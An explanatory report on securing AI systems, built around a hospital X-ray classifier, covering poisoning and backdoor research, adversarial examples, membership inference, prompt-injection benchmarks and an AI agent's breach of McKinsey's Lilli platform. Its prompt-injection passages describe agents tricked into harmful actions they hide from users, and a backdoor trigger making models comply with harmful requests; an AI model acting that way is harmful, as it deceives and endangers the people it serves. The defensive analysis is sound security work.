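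A valid signature shows only that the file is the one the vendor signed, so a model that somebody poisoned during training will still pass the check. ETSI therefore also requires organisations to repeat evaluations on any released model they intend to use, and to justify in writing the use of a poorly documented one. The hospital could meet the first requirement by testing each update on a few hundred of its own X-rays with known diagnoses before using it in patient care.

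Supplier checks also have to cover the suppliers' own suppliers. Tom's Hardware reported a 2026 breach at Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI and handles data for model developers. The attackers got in through LiteLLM, an open-source tool that Mercor used, and allegedly took about four terabytes of data. Meta paused its contracts with Mercor. Meta's own defences could not have stopped the break-in, and a contract that covered only Mercor's passwords would have missed the weakness in LiteLLM.

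### Poisoned training data

The ordinary defences against data poisoning are change control and provenance records. Change control requires a record and someone else's approval for every change to the data, and provenance records show where each item came from. Both work best after the data arrive and before training starts.

Suppose the vendor has 100,000 labelled X-rays, and an employee quietly changes 50 labels from diseased to clear. If the vendor took a hash of the dataset when the radiologists finished, a second hash before training will reveal that something changed, and even one altered label would be enough. A spot check is much weaker. If a radiologist re-reads 1,000 X-rays chosen at random, each altered label has a 1% chance of being in the sample, and the chance of missing all 50 is roughly

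(1 − 0.01)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.6

So the radiologist will more likely than not find nothing wrong. But comparing the hashes reveals the tampering only because it happened after the data was approved. If the employee helped assign the original labels, the two hashes will match, and the vendor will have only the spot check to rely on.

Data from public sources present the same difficulty on a larger scale, since they may have been poisoned before anyone collected them. ETSI accepts that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all". It requires them to record where public data came from and how they used it, and recommends noting the web address and the time of collection. If someone later reports that a public collection of X-rays was poisoned on a certain date, these records can help the vendor find out whether its model was trained on the poisoned data, though they do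 not prevent the poisoning itself.

In 2023, Bezombes and colleagues judged that existing standards left the traceability of data and AI components largely unaddressed. Developers combine and transform data from many sources, so a record of the original sources may not be enough to reconstruct what the model was trained on. ETSI's provisions partly fill this gap. Because the vendor holds the training data, the hospital can do little about the gap directly and has to rely on its contract.

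### Floods of queries

A rate limit caps how many requests a user can make in a given time. It is a standard defence against denial of service, and ETSI cites it as an example of how to protect a model that outside customers can query. It also hinders attempts to copy a model by collecting its answers.

If the hospital takes 300 chest X-rays a day, it could cap each account at 500 scores a day. An attacker who needed 100,000 scores to build an imitation would then need 200 days, during which someone might notice an account that hits its limit every day. With ten stolen accounts, the attacker would need only 20 days. A rate limit does not help against a single doctored X-ray, which takes only one request.

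Limiting the number of requests also doesn't stop the "sponge examples" that Bezombes and colleagues describe, which are inputs built to make a model compute for as long as possible. A few of them could stall a system without exceeding any request limit, so the operator needs to limit computing time too. The hospital's classifier is less vulnerable because it resizes every X-ray to the same grid and runs the same calculation. Language models are more exposed because a long answer takes more computation than a short one.

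### Logs, incident plans and patches

Once an attack has begun, logging helps the hospital notice it and later work out what happened. ETSI requires operators to log what users and the system do, and recommends analysing the logs for unexpected changes in the model's behaviour. Such changes might come from poisoning or from a gradual change in the data.

Bezombes and colleagues suggest a simple version of this, in which users who know a system's normal error rates treat a departure from them as a possible sign of an incident. They add that the check suits large-scale attacks better than targeted ones. About three of the hospital's 300 daily X-rays show the disease. The radiologists would probably notice within days if an attacker suppressed every flag, but the day's total would still look normal if the attacker suppressed only one patient's flag.

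An incident plan sets out who does what when someone reports an incident. Most of an existing plan also applies to AI systems, including whom to call and how to preserve evidence. Megas and colleagues add some steps for AI, such as reducing the data and tools a model can access and restoring an earlier version of the model.

Patching removes known weaknesses before anyone exploits them. It works as usual for the operating system, the viewer and the machine-learning libraries. However, NIST warns that minor configuration changes can significantly alter a model's behaviour. A patch to the program that resizes X-rays might slightly change the brightness values that reach the model, and therefore change its scores. After a patch, the IT department therefore has to check the classifier's results as well as whether it still starts up.

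Weaknesses in the model itself are harder to patch because there is no faulty line of code to correct, and the vendor may have to train a new model. Megas and colleagues point out that earlier versions can share the weakness, so reverting to one may not help. ETSI requires developers to provide security updates only "where possible", and to have contingency plans for when they can't. It also recommends testing a major update as if it were a new model. A supplier that left a known hole in ordinary software open indefinitely would look negligent, but one that did so with a model may be doing all it can.

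### A break-in at McKinsey

McKinsey's consultants use an internal AI platform called Lilli for research and client work. On 28 February 2026 the security firm CodeWall had an autonomous AI agent probe the platform without a login. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that the agent found 22 access points that required no authentication, and through them a flaw that allowed SQL injection, a decades-old technique in which an attacker enters text that a database runs as a command. In less than two hours the agent could read and change the production database, which gave it access to 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 confidential files and 57,000 user accounts.

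These figures describe what the agent could reach, and how much data anyone took is disputed. D'Angelo, in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*, reports that McKinsey fixed the flaws within hours and that outside investigators found no evidence of access to client data. CodeWall did not publish its exact method. Both accounts could be largely true, since an intruder may have full access to a database without opening a particular client's files.

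The agent got in entirely through ordinary weaknesses, and ordinary controls would have stopped it: a login on every access point and a database that doesn't treat users' text as commands. D'Angelo and a security director quoted in The Stack both read the case this way. A less ordinary threat was that the agent could then have rewritten the 95 system prompts in the same database, which are standing instructions for how a language model should behave. The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* points out that an attacker could have silently changed how Lilli worked for 43,000 users. The only visible sign would have been somewhat different advice, with no new program or crashed server.

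A conventional control could also have caught that if someone had applied it to prompts. ETSI recommends an audit log of changes to system prompts and other settings that affect how a model works. The hospital's classifier has no prompt, but its threshold is one of those settings. An intruder who raised it from 0.5 to 0.99 would suppress most of the flags without altering the model's parameters, so a check of the parameter file would not detect the change.

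### The hospital's existing controls

Before it bought the classifier, the hospital already had a security programme for its patient records. Its main controls carry over as follows:

| Existing control | For the classifier | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Locked server room | Works unchanged | The classifier's server is like any other |
| Staff logins with a second factor | Works unchanged | Keeps strangers out of the viewer and the settings |
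| Encrypted links between scanner, archive and server | Works unchanged | Nobody can read or alter X-rays on the way |
| Access rights by job | Needs extending | Must cover the parameter file, the threshold and the accounts that software uses |
| Checks for altered files | Needs extending | Must cover the parameters, the threshold and the resizing program |
| Log of who opens each record | Needs extending | Must also record the score, the threshold and the model version |
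| Security questions for suppliers | Needs extending | Must ask where the training data came from and who could change the labels |
| Patching | Needs extending | Must include machine-learning libraries and a check of the scores afterwards |
| Incident plan | Needs extending | Must name who can switch the classifier off |
| Filter that stops e-mails containing patients' names | Does nothing | A stolen parameter file contains no names |
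| Virus scan of incoming images | Does nothing for the model | A doctored X-ray contains no malicious code |

Most of the extensions take little work. Adding the parameter file to the files the hospital checks every night might take an afternoon, if someone in IT knows where it is. The supplier questions take more effort, because the supplier may not want to answer them and the hospital may not know what a good answer looks like.

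The virus scan is still worth having because it protects the server from infected files. To reduce the risk from doctored X-rays, the hospital could accept images only from senders it trusts. NIST lists a control of this kind as a candidate for its overlay. The control would block images from unknown senders, but not from an attacker inside an authorised clinic's network.

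## Which attacks need defences that ordinary security lacks?

Ordinary security controls mostly check who is acting and whether that person has permission. A doctored X-ray from an authorised clinic passes these checks, because the harm comes from what the model does with a permitted input.

The error comes from the combined effect of millions of parameters, none of which is wrong on its own. There is therefore no faulty line of code to patch, and even a newly trained version will probably have similar weaknesses.

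### The replacement test on harder cases

The replacement test from Nolte and colleagues is whether a weakness would disappear if human-written rules replaced the model. The test is easy to apply to a login page or to small changes in brightness, but other cases are less clear.

Suppose the hospital adds a language-model assistant that reads referral letters and drafts bookings. Someone hides a sentence in a letter telling the assistant to treat the request as not urgent. This weakness is specific to AI, because the hidden sentence would have no effect if the hospital replaced the language model with a program that copied the "urgent" box from a standard form.

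Copying the classifier by collecting its scores is harder to classify, because someone could copy a hand-written scoring rule in the same way. If the rule adds one point for each of ten symptoms, about a dozen queries will reveal it. The weakness remains when a hand-written rule replaces the classifier, so by this test it is ordinary. Yet copying a model is a standard example of a confidentiality attack, which Article 15(5) of the AI Act lists as AI-specific. A closely related attack, finding out whether a particular patient's X-ray was in the training set, is AI-specific by the same test, because a hand-written rule has no training set.

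The test therefore works better on individual weaknesses than on the Act's categories. Nolte and colleagues offer it only as a suggestion. They want technical standards to define the term and require a process for identifying such vulnerabilities.

### Adversarial examples

CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the draft European standard prEN 18282, defines an adversarial example as an input with a small change that causes significantly different and unwanted behaviour. The attacker makes the change while the system is in use and doesn't alter the model.

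The attack uses the same calculation as training but applies it to the image instead of the parameters. Someone with a copy of the model can work out how the error would change if each pixel were slightly brighter, then adjust all the pixels together.

A simplified example shows why tiny changes can be enough. Suppose the classifier resizes every X-ray to 224 by 224 points, about 50,000 in all, with brightness running from 0 for black to 1 for white. Let a full unit of brightness at any one point move the score by 0.01, up at some points and down at others. An attacker then changes every point by 0.001, always in the direction that lowers the score:

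50,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.5

The score falls from 0.9 to 0.4, below the threshold of 0.5, so the flag disappears. The change to the image is too small for a screen with 256 shades of grey to show.

Random noise of the same size would have almost no effect, because the upward and downward changes would mostly cancel out. The typical shift would be about √50,000 × 0.001 × 0.01, or 0.002. Small effects can add up in much the same way in real models, although these are not simple sums. A classifier that works well with a noisy scanner may therefore still fail against an attacker, so a vendor's tests with random noise are poor evidence of resistance to attack.

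The usual defence is adversarial training, in which engineers generate altered images, label them correctly and train the model on them, repeating the process as the model changes. This helps much more against the kinds of alteration included in training than against others, and it may reduce accuracy on ordinary images. Blurring or compressing incoming X-rays can also remove small alterations, but an attacker who knows about the filter can design alterations that survive it.

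### Accuracy under attack

To compare defences, researchers need a measure that takes account of the attacker's choices. Accuracy under attack is the share of cases a model still gets right under the worst change of size at most ε (epsilon):

accuracy under attack = share of test cases where f(x + δ) = y for every change δ of size at most ε

Here x is the original X-ray, y is its correct label and f is the classifier. A case counts as a failure if even one alteration succeeds, however many others leave the answer unchanged. When ε is zero, the measure equals ordinary accuracy.

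Nobody can try every possible change, so testers search for harmful ones. Suppose the classifier gets 950 of 1,000 test X-rays right, and the testers find changes within the limit that make it misclassify 300 of those. They will report 65% accuracy under attack. Any such result is an upper bound on the true figure, because a more thorough search might have caused more errors.

It also depends on how they measure size. One option is the largest change at any single point, which was 0.001 in the simplified attack. Another is the overall length of the change, found by squaring the change at every point, adding the squares and taking the square root. For the same attack, this gives 0.001 × √50,000, or about 0.22. If a vendor declares "65% under attack" without giving ε and the measure of size, the hospital learns very little from the figure.

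### The guarantee from randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can prove that no change up to a certain overall length will alter an answer. The system makes many copies of an X-ray, adds fresh random noise to every point of each copy, runs the classifier on all of them, and returns the most common answer. The noise follows the normal distribution (the bell curve), and its standard deviation σ (sigma) sets its strength.

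Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning answer and pB the probability that it gets the runner-up. The answer cannot change for any alteration whose length is below this radius:

radius = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

The function Φ⁻¹, the inverse normal, converts a probability into a position on the bell curve. It gives the number of standard deviations from the middle at which that share of the curve lies to the left. For 0.9 it is about 1.28 and for 0.1 about −1.28. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1:

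radius = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64

The guarantee holds because the noise is wide compared with the attacker's alteration. The noisy copies form a cloud around the original X-ray, and an alteration shifts the whole cloud by the alteration's length. If the shift is small, the old and new clouds largely overlap, so most of the votes must stay the same. In the worst case, an alteration of length r lowers Φ⁻¹(pA) by r/σ. A length of 0.3 lowers it from 1.28 to 0.68, which leaves the winner with about 75% of the votes, and a length of 0.64 lowers it to zero, which ties the vote.

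The simplified attack had a length of 0.22, so it could not change this answer. But brightening every pixel by one shade out of 256 has a length of about 0.88, and turning one pixel from black to white has a length of 1. Both changes are outside the radius, though neither would matter to a radiologist. The guarantee covers only changes that are small by one mathematical measure, and a slight rotation or a longer exposure can easily exceed the radius.

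Another limit is that the guarantee applies to wrong answers too. If the classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies of a diseased lung's X-ray as clear, the same radius protects that wrong answer. To get a useful figure, the vendor has to count only the test X-rays that the smoothed classifier gets right and whose radius is at least ε. This gives a lower bound on its accuracy under attack, while a search for harmful changes gives an upper bound.

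Smoothing also has practical drawbacks. The vendor can only estimate pA and pB from a sample of noisy copies, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. Each X-ray may also need thousands of runs instead of one. Noise with σ = 0.5 has a standard deviation of half the range from black to white, which is enough to hide a faint shadow on a lung. Weaker noise keeps more detail but usually gives a smaller radius. At any noise level, smoothing an X-ray cannot show that nobody tampered with the training data.

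### Poisoned data and poisoned models

Data poisoning happens before a system is in use, and its effects may not appear until months later. The attacker often aims to create a backdoor, a behaviour that occurs only when the input contains a particular trigger. A classifier with a backdoor might read X-rays normally but report no disease in any image with a certain small mark in one corner. The vendor's test images don't have the mark, so the classifier would pass its accuracy test.

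Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker must control a fixed percentage of a language model's training data to poison it, as earlier work had assumed. If so, larger models would be harder to poison, because developers train them on more data. Their paper, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, was a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, the AI developer Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

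They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) of training text per parameter, and for the two smaller sizes they also tried half and double that amount. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which paired a trigger phrase with gibberish. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

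The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers measured this by perplexity, roughly how unpredictable a text is, and counted a rise of more than 50 as success. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. If the attacker had needed to poison 0.1%, as earlier work had assumed, the attack on that model would have required about 155,000 documents.

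Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. They also found it during fine-tuning, the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, with a trigger that made the model comply with harmful requests it otherwise refused. In each case, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data.

These results concern language models with fairly simple backdoors, and Anthropic describes the behaviours in the main experiment as low-stakes. The results don't show how many doctored X-rays would poison a lung classifier. The gibberish would also be fairly easy to filter out of a training set, while documents that teach a model to answer in fluent German would be harder to spot.

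But the results weaken one ordinary defence, the spot check. The largest training set would hold about 155 million documents if they were all the same length as the poisoned ones. A reviewer who read 10,000 of them at random would have a 1.6% chance of finding any of the 250 poisoned documents.

Model poisoning could reach the X-ray vendor through a general image model that it downloads and trains further on lung X-rays. If the downloaded model contains a backdoor, the product will be compromised even if the vendor's own data is clean. Further training on clean data may weaken the backdoor, but Souly and colleagues saw this happen slowly, and to different degrees depending on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. They had too few cases to explain the differences, so a vendor cannot count on its own training to remove a backdoor. Having a radiologist read the unflagged X-rays too is a safeguard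 that works for any trigger, though it gives up much of the time the classifier was meant to save.

### Confidentiality attacks

An attacker can breach a model's confidentiality without altering anything. CEN-CENELEC lists three kinds of confidentiality attack, all of which use a system's visible outputs. Model extraction produces a copy of the model from its answers. Membership inference determines whether a particular record was in the training data. Model inversion reconstructs information about the training data, such as a rough image of a face that a recognition system learned to identify.

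Membership inference is possible because models tend to be more confident about examples they were trained on. Suppose the vendor trained the classifier only on patients from a tuberculosis clinic. Someone with a neighbour's old X-ray could submit it and get a score of 0.998, when comparable new images usually score about 0.9. The higher score suggests that the neighbour attended the clinic. The person never opened a medical file, and the log shows only an ordinary query.

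The system can limit the damage by revealing less. A radiologist needs the flag but may not need the score to three decimal places, and a rounded score gives an attacker less information. A rate limit does little against membership inference, which may take only a few queries.

Differential privacy offers stronger protection, but it has to be part of training. The training program limits how much any single record can move the parameters and adds random noise, so the finished model would be almost equally likely with or without that record. This puts a mathematical limit on what an attacker can learn about one patient. The noise tends to reduce accuracy, particularly for rare conditions with few examples, and the vendor has to decide how much loss is acceptable.

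### Prompt injection

The hospital's classifier takes in only brightness values, so nobody can give it instructions, but someone can write instructions to the hospital's assistant in a referral letter it reads. The assistant's language model receives the hospital's instructions and the text of the letter in one sequence, and only its training leads it to treat them differently. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and users' text to a database separately. Language models have no equally reliable separation, and The Decoder reports that OpenAI has conceded that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

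In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instructions into the system. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides them in a document, web page or other material that the system will process. Indirect attacks are the greater worry for the hospital because the attacker only has to send a letter and doesn't need a login. They also seem harder to stop. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, about 0.05% of direct attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's August 2026 tests, compared with 3.77% of indirect ones. The two tests used different attacks, so the comparison is rough.

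*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models in 41 scenarios. An attack usually had to make the AI agent take a specified harmful action and leave any sign of it out of its final reply. In one scenario, the attack had to make an e-mail assistant mark an urgent message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from its summary. The user would have seen a normal summary and missed the deadline.

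Participants succeeded 8,648 times, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues regard these figures as an upper limit for single-turn attacks, because participants could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for. Real attackers would usually have to guess both, but they might also continue over several turns, which the competition did not allow.

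Newer models do much better on attacks collected in such competitions. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) reports tests by Gray Swan, the security firm that runs the competitions, using 1,804 attacks that had worked well across several models. An attacker given 15 attempts had a 1.0% chance of succeeding against Fable 5.1 and a 4.8% chance against Claude Opus 5. For other companies' models, the lowest figure was 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%.

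These scores don't stay valid for long. When Anthropic released Opus 5, the model scored 2.0% on an earlier version of the benchmark. In the September results it scored 4.8%, probably mostly because they included nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. Anthropic warns that a fixed set of known attacks can give a false sense of security.

It therefore also reports tests with an automated attacker that Gray Swan had trained on the same 40 coding scenarios, using earlier Claude models. The attacker had 200 attempts at each scenario. Some runs added probes, which inspect incoming material for hidden instructions before the model acts on it:

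| Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios with at least one success, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

Fable 5.1 was ahead of Opus 5 on the fixed attacks but well behind it here. A hospital choosing between them on the benchmark alone might pick the one that a persistent attacker could manipulate more easily. The conditions favour the attacker, since few real attackers could practise on the hospital's own system or make 200 attempts unnoticed.

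Other tests give quite different numbers. In *INFUSE*, a benchmark published in October 2026, an AI judge found that attacks had compromised 19.6% of runs on average, while a simpler automatic check put the figure at 15.4%. The rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was low, at 3.2%, only because a cost limit had cut its runs short. The benchmarks differ in their models, scenarios and definitions of success, so a rate from one of them is a poor guide to the chance of an incident at the hospital.

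Since some attacks will get through, the hospital also has to limit what a successful one can do. Anthropic's coding product runs probes on incoming material and has a separate check that blocks dangerous actions. For the hospital's assistant, ordinary access rights would prevent some of the harm. If the assistant can draft a booking but not cancel one, a hidden instruction to cancel tomorrow's scans will fail even if the model follows it. A hidden instruction to treat a patient as not urgent could still succeed, because judging urgency is part of the assistant's job, so a member of staff has to read the letter too.

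### What prEN 18282 covers

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC wrote prEN 18282, which is still a draft, to support Article 15(5). The public enquiry closed on 15 July 2026, according to the draft's entry from the German standards body DIN, *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

The draft covers only AI-specific cybersecurity. Conventional requirements for the surrounding computer systems "remain applicable but are outside the scope". A vendor could therefore meet every clause and still have an unprotected login page, which it would have to fix under some other standard. This avoids repeating existing standards, but somebody then has to work out how the standards fit together. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) makes this criticism about the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products. It notes that separate committees are writing the standards for that law and for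 the AI Act, on different timetables and without a published comparison of their requirements.

The core of the draft follows five verbs in Article 15(5): prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. It applies each of these steps to data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion (which includes adversarial examples), confidentiality attacks and model flaws, with a separate clause for each of the 25 combinations. CEN-CENELEC uses "control" for measures that limit the consequences of an attack over time, so that a system can keep running at an acceptable risk. The term is broader in ordinary security, where it covers any safeguard.

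The vendor of the X-ray classifier could try to prevent poisoning by restricting who can edit labels, and might detect it by noticing that the model clears an odd group of images. It could respond by telling hospitals to stop relying on the classifier, and resolve the problem by removing the tampered data and training a new model. Radiologists would control the harm by reading every X-ray until the new model is ready. Any security department would recognise two of these measures, even though the attack is specific to AI.

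Prompt injection fits this structure less well. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that the list of vulnerabilities in Article 15(5) suits AI agents poorly, though the Act's wider duty to manage foreseeable misuse partly makes up for this. CEN-CENELEC defines direct and indirect prompt injection, but it covers threats to generative AI models in a single clause of about a page, without the five separate steps. That seems thin given the 2026 test results, although some of the clauses on evasion may also apply to prompt injection.

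The draft has separate testing clauses for poisoning, adversarial attacks, confidentiality, and exploitation of the model or algorithm. Other clauses cover red-team tests, in which testers play the attacker, when to retest a system, and the criteria for passing. Another covers what testers assume the attacker knows, which can completely change the result. An attacker with the parameter file can calculate how each point of an X-ray affects the score, while one who sees only the flags has to experiment. If the vendor tests against the less informed attacker, it will report higher accuracy under attack, but that figure will no longer be reliable once someone leaks the file.

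CEN-CENELEC also states that "it is not possible to eliminate all cybersecurity risks" and that its measures do not guarantee protection against every attack. If a technique is not reasonably attainable for a certain kind of system, the provider may use another, as long as it justifies the choice in its technical documentation. Some such flexibility is unavoidable while even the best defences sometimes fail. However, two vendors could follow the same standard and sell classifiers with very different resistance to attack, and a hospital would have to compare their test results to find out.

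## How far does back-up planning carry over to AI systems?

Contingency planning means preparing to keep a service running through a disruption or to restore it afterward. Hospitals made such plans for their computers long before they bought AI, and the fallback plan in the 2019 guidelines looks like an addition to them. If the server room floods or someone deletes a file, the existing plans work about as well for a classifier as for a patient database. They work less well when the model keeps running but gives bad answers, because they are mostly designed for systems that stop when they fail.

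### Planning for an outage

*Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems* (Swanson, Bowen and colleagues, 2010), which NIST published for US government agencies, describes the usual method of back-up planning. Planners start with a business impact analysis, in which they work out which tasks depend on a system and how long people can manage without it. They use this analysis to set limits on downtime and data loss.

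Suppose the hospital's radiologists can read 180 X-rays a day when the classifier is down, leaving 120 of the day's 300 unread. If the department decides that no more than 240 may be waiting at once, its maximum tolerable downtime is two days. The recovery time objective, the longest the system itself may stay down, has to be shorter than that because someone still has to check the repaired classifier and run the waiting X-rays through it.

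The recovery point objective is the point before the disruption to which the hospital needs to recover its data. If it backs up its data every midnight and the server fails at 6 p.m., it loses 18 hours of scores. It can probably accept that, because the X-rays are still in the archive and the classifier can score them again.

Faster recovery costs more, so the hospital looks for the cheapest arrangement that meets its objectives. It stores copies of its data away from the building and arranges an alternate site. A cold site has only space, power and connections; a warm site also has some of the equipment; and a hot site is ready to run. With two days available, a warm site would probably be enough.

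Swanson and colleagues also recommend more demanding exercises for higher-impact systems. For a low-impact system, staff can talk through an imaginary disruption. For a moderate-impact system, they practise restoring from a back-up, and for a high-impact system, they switch to the alternate site and then carry out a full recovery.

ISO 22301, the international standard for business continuity, applies much the same sequence to a whole organisation. A hospital using it would plan for extra radiologists as well as a spare server.

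The EU's NIS 2 Directive makes some back-up planning compulsory for the organisations it covers, which include many hospitals. Article 21 requires "business continuity, such as backup management and disaster recovery, and crisis management". It takes an "all-hazards approach", which covers accidents such as a burst pipe as well as attacks. It sets no recovery times, and the measures must be proportionate to the organisation's size and risks.

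The AI Act is less specific about what the vendor must provide. Article 15(4), in the text on the AI Act Service Desk, requires resilience but only permits redundancy, which providers "may" use to achieve it. A vendor could therefore comply without supplying a second model or a spare server if other measures made the classifier resilient enough.

### Restoring a model

In one respect the classifier is easier to back up than patient records, which change every minute. Its parameters stay the same until the vendor sends an update, so the hospital needs only one good copy and a spare of each version. A model with 25 million parameters, at four bytes each, takes up 100 megabytes. After restoring the model, the hospital can compare its hash with the original's to confirm that every parameter is the same as before.

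But restoring the parameters alone may not restore the classifier's behaviour. Suppose diseased lungs typically scored 0.7 on version 2 and score 0.5 on version 3, so the vendor lowered the threshold from 0.6 to 0.4 with the update. If the IT department restores version 3 with the old threshold, the classifier will run normally but miss most diseased lungs. The hospital therefore has to test the parameters, threshold, resizing program and software libraries as a set and save them together.

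The back-up set for the language-model assistant that reads referral letters includes the system prompt, the assistant's permissions and any documents it consults. Staff may edit the prompt every few days on a settings page that the back-up plan omits. In that case, the recovery point objective matters more for the prompt than for the model.

The training data is also worth backing up, but the vendor has to do that. If the vendor loses the data, it can still supply copies of the existing classifier but may be unable to train a corrected one.

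Rolling back, or returning to an earlier version after a bad update, also carries over from ordinary software. It is especially useful for a model because nobody has to find the fault first. If version 3 starts to miss disease that version 2 caught, the hospital can reinstall version 2 the same afternoon and leave the vendor to investigate. However, version 2 may no longer suit the hospital. If the vendor trained version 3 to handle images from a new scanner, version 2 will do badly on them, so the hospital should test it on recent X-rays before relying on it again.

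### A failure with no outage

A contingency plan takes effect only when someone activates it. Swanson and colleagues suggest basing that decision on the damage to the system, the system's importance, and whether the outage will last longer than the recovery time objective. They also tie contingency strategies to availability, not to confidentiality or integrity. When a new scanner causes the classifier to make errors, nothing is damaged and there is no outage, so nobody activates the plan.

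The recovery time objective then says little about how long patients are at risk. Suppose the new scanner cuts the share of diseased X-rays that the classifier catches from 90% to 60%. With three diseased X-rays a day, it now misses 1.2 a day on average instead of 0.3. As a check, a radiologist re-reads ten of the 290 or so unflagged X-rays each day. The expected wait before the radiologist finds even one missed case is

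290 ÷ (10 × 1.2) ≈ 24 days

One missed case would not prove much, since the classifier had missed some before. The IT department might be able to reinstall an earlier version in an hour, but several weeks would have passed before anyone knew it was necessary.

The plan therefore needs triggers that do not depend on an outage. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* lists drift detection, which looks for changes in incoming data, as a separate check from having spare components. At the hospital, a simple drift check would compare each image's brightness and scanner type with those in the training data. This could catch the new scanner on its first day, long before anyone had counted the missed cases. It would also raise false alarms, because many new scanners cause no trouble.

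Someone has to decide what to do about each alarm. Swanson and colleagues want one named person, with a named successor, to have the authority to activate a plan, and they expect this person to be a senior manager such as the chief information officer. That choice makes sense for a flood, but whether a classifier has become too unreliable to use is a medical question, so the head of radiology is probably a better choice. The decision is also harder because it means switching off a system that appears to work and giving colleagues 120 more X-rays a day than they have time to read.

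### Back-ups of a poisoned model

Swanson and colleagues advise checking after a restoration that the recovered data is complete and up to date with the last back-up. If someone poisoned the model before that back-up, the restored copy will pass this check but still be poisoned.

Suppose someone tampers with the vendor's labels in January, the vendor releases version 3 in March, and a radiologist notices odd results in October. If the hospital keeps 90 days of nightly back-ups, all of them contain version 3. The hospital would have done better to keep one copy of every version it had used.

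A back-up can contain the same compromise as the system it is meant to restore. Security teams already face this with ransomware, which can sit in a network for weeks before anyone notices, so careful organisations keep some older copies offline. An investigator can often find the ransomware program and see when it arrived, but a poisoned model contains no such program, and its parameters look like any others. To choose a safe version, a hospital using the model has to know when the tampering happened, which depends on the vendor's records of its training data. Without those records, nobody can tell whether an earlier version is clean.

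A recovery point objective helps little here because it is based on the assumption that newer data is better. After poisoning, the hospital wants the newest version from before the tampering, however old that is. If no such version exists, the vendor has to clean the data, train a new model and test it. That could easily take months, but the department can tolerate only two days.

### When the supplier withdraws the model

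Restoring a model also requires a copy of it. The hospital runs the classifier on its own server, but many organisations use a large language model over the internet and never receive its parameters. In June 2026, Anthropic's customers lost access to two such models for 19 days.

On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. AlternativeTo's *Anthropic disables all Fable 5 and Mythos 5 model access* reports that the order also covered foreign nationals working at Anthropic. The company disabled both models for all customers, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that the government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added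 more safeguards. Customers regained access to Fable 5 on Anthropic's own platforms on 1 July.

Nothing had broken, and no customer could have restored the models from a back-up. Spare servers would not have helped, because the order applied to the models wherever they ran. Customers' recovery time depended on negotiations between the company and the government.

If the hospital had built its referral assistant on Fable 5, it would have needed another model. Anthropic's other models were unaffected, so switching to one of those would have been the quickest solution. The hospital would still have had to check that its prompt worked with the replacement, which is much easier before a withdrawal than during one. If a wider order had removed the older models too, only a different supplier would have helped.

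Article 21 of NIS 2 requires organisations to manage the security of their supply chain and consider the vulnerabilities specific to each direct supplier. Organisations could reasonably read this, together with the duty on business continuity, as a reason to plan for suddenly losing a supplier. Swanson and colleagues warn that a commercial alternate site may not have room for all its customers if a disaster affects many of them at once. A rival AI company might also lack capacity if a popular model becomes unavailable and many of its users need a replacement at the same time.

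### Errors that two models share

A second server running the same classifier protects the hospital if the first server fails, but it makes the same mistakes. To guard against wrong answers, the hospital might buy a second classifier from another vendor and have a radiologist read any X-ray on which the two disagree. This fails when both classifiers make the same mistake, because the X-ray isn't sent to the radiologist.

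How often this happens depends on whether they tend to fail on the same X-rays. Let p be the share of X-rays that each classifier gets wrong, and r the correlation between their errors. The correlation is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both classifiers fail on exactly the same images. Then

share both get wrong = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

If each is wrong 5% of the time and the errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, of X-rays. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, the figure is

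0.0025 + 0.6 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.031

or 3.1%. At 300 X-rays a day, that is about nine shared mistakes instead of fewer than one. Once the first classifier has made a mistake, there is a 62% chance that the second has made it too.

The correlation also makes the two classifiers disagree less often, which staff could easily mistake for a sign that both are reliable. They would disagree on about 28 X-rays a day if their errors were independent, but on only about 11 with a correlation of 0.6.

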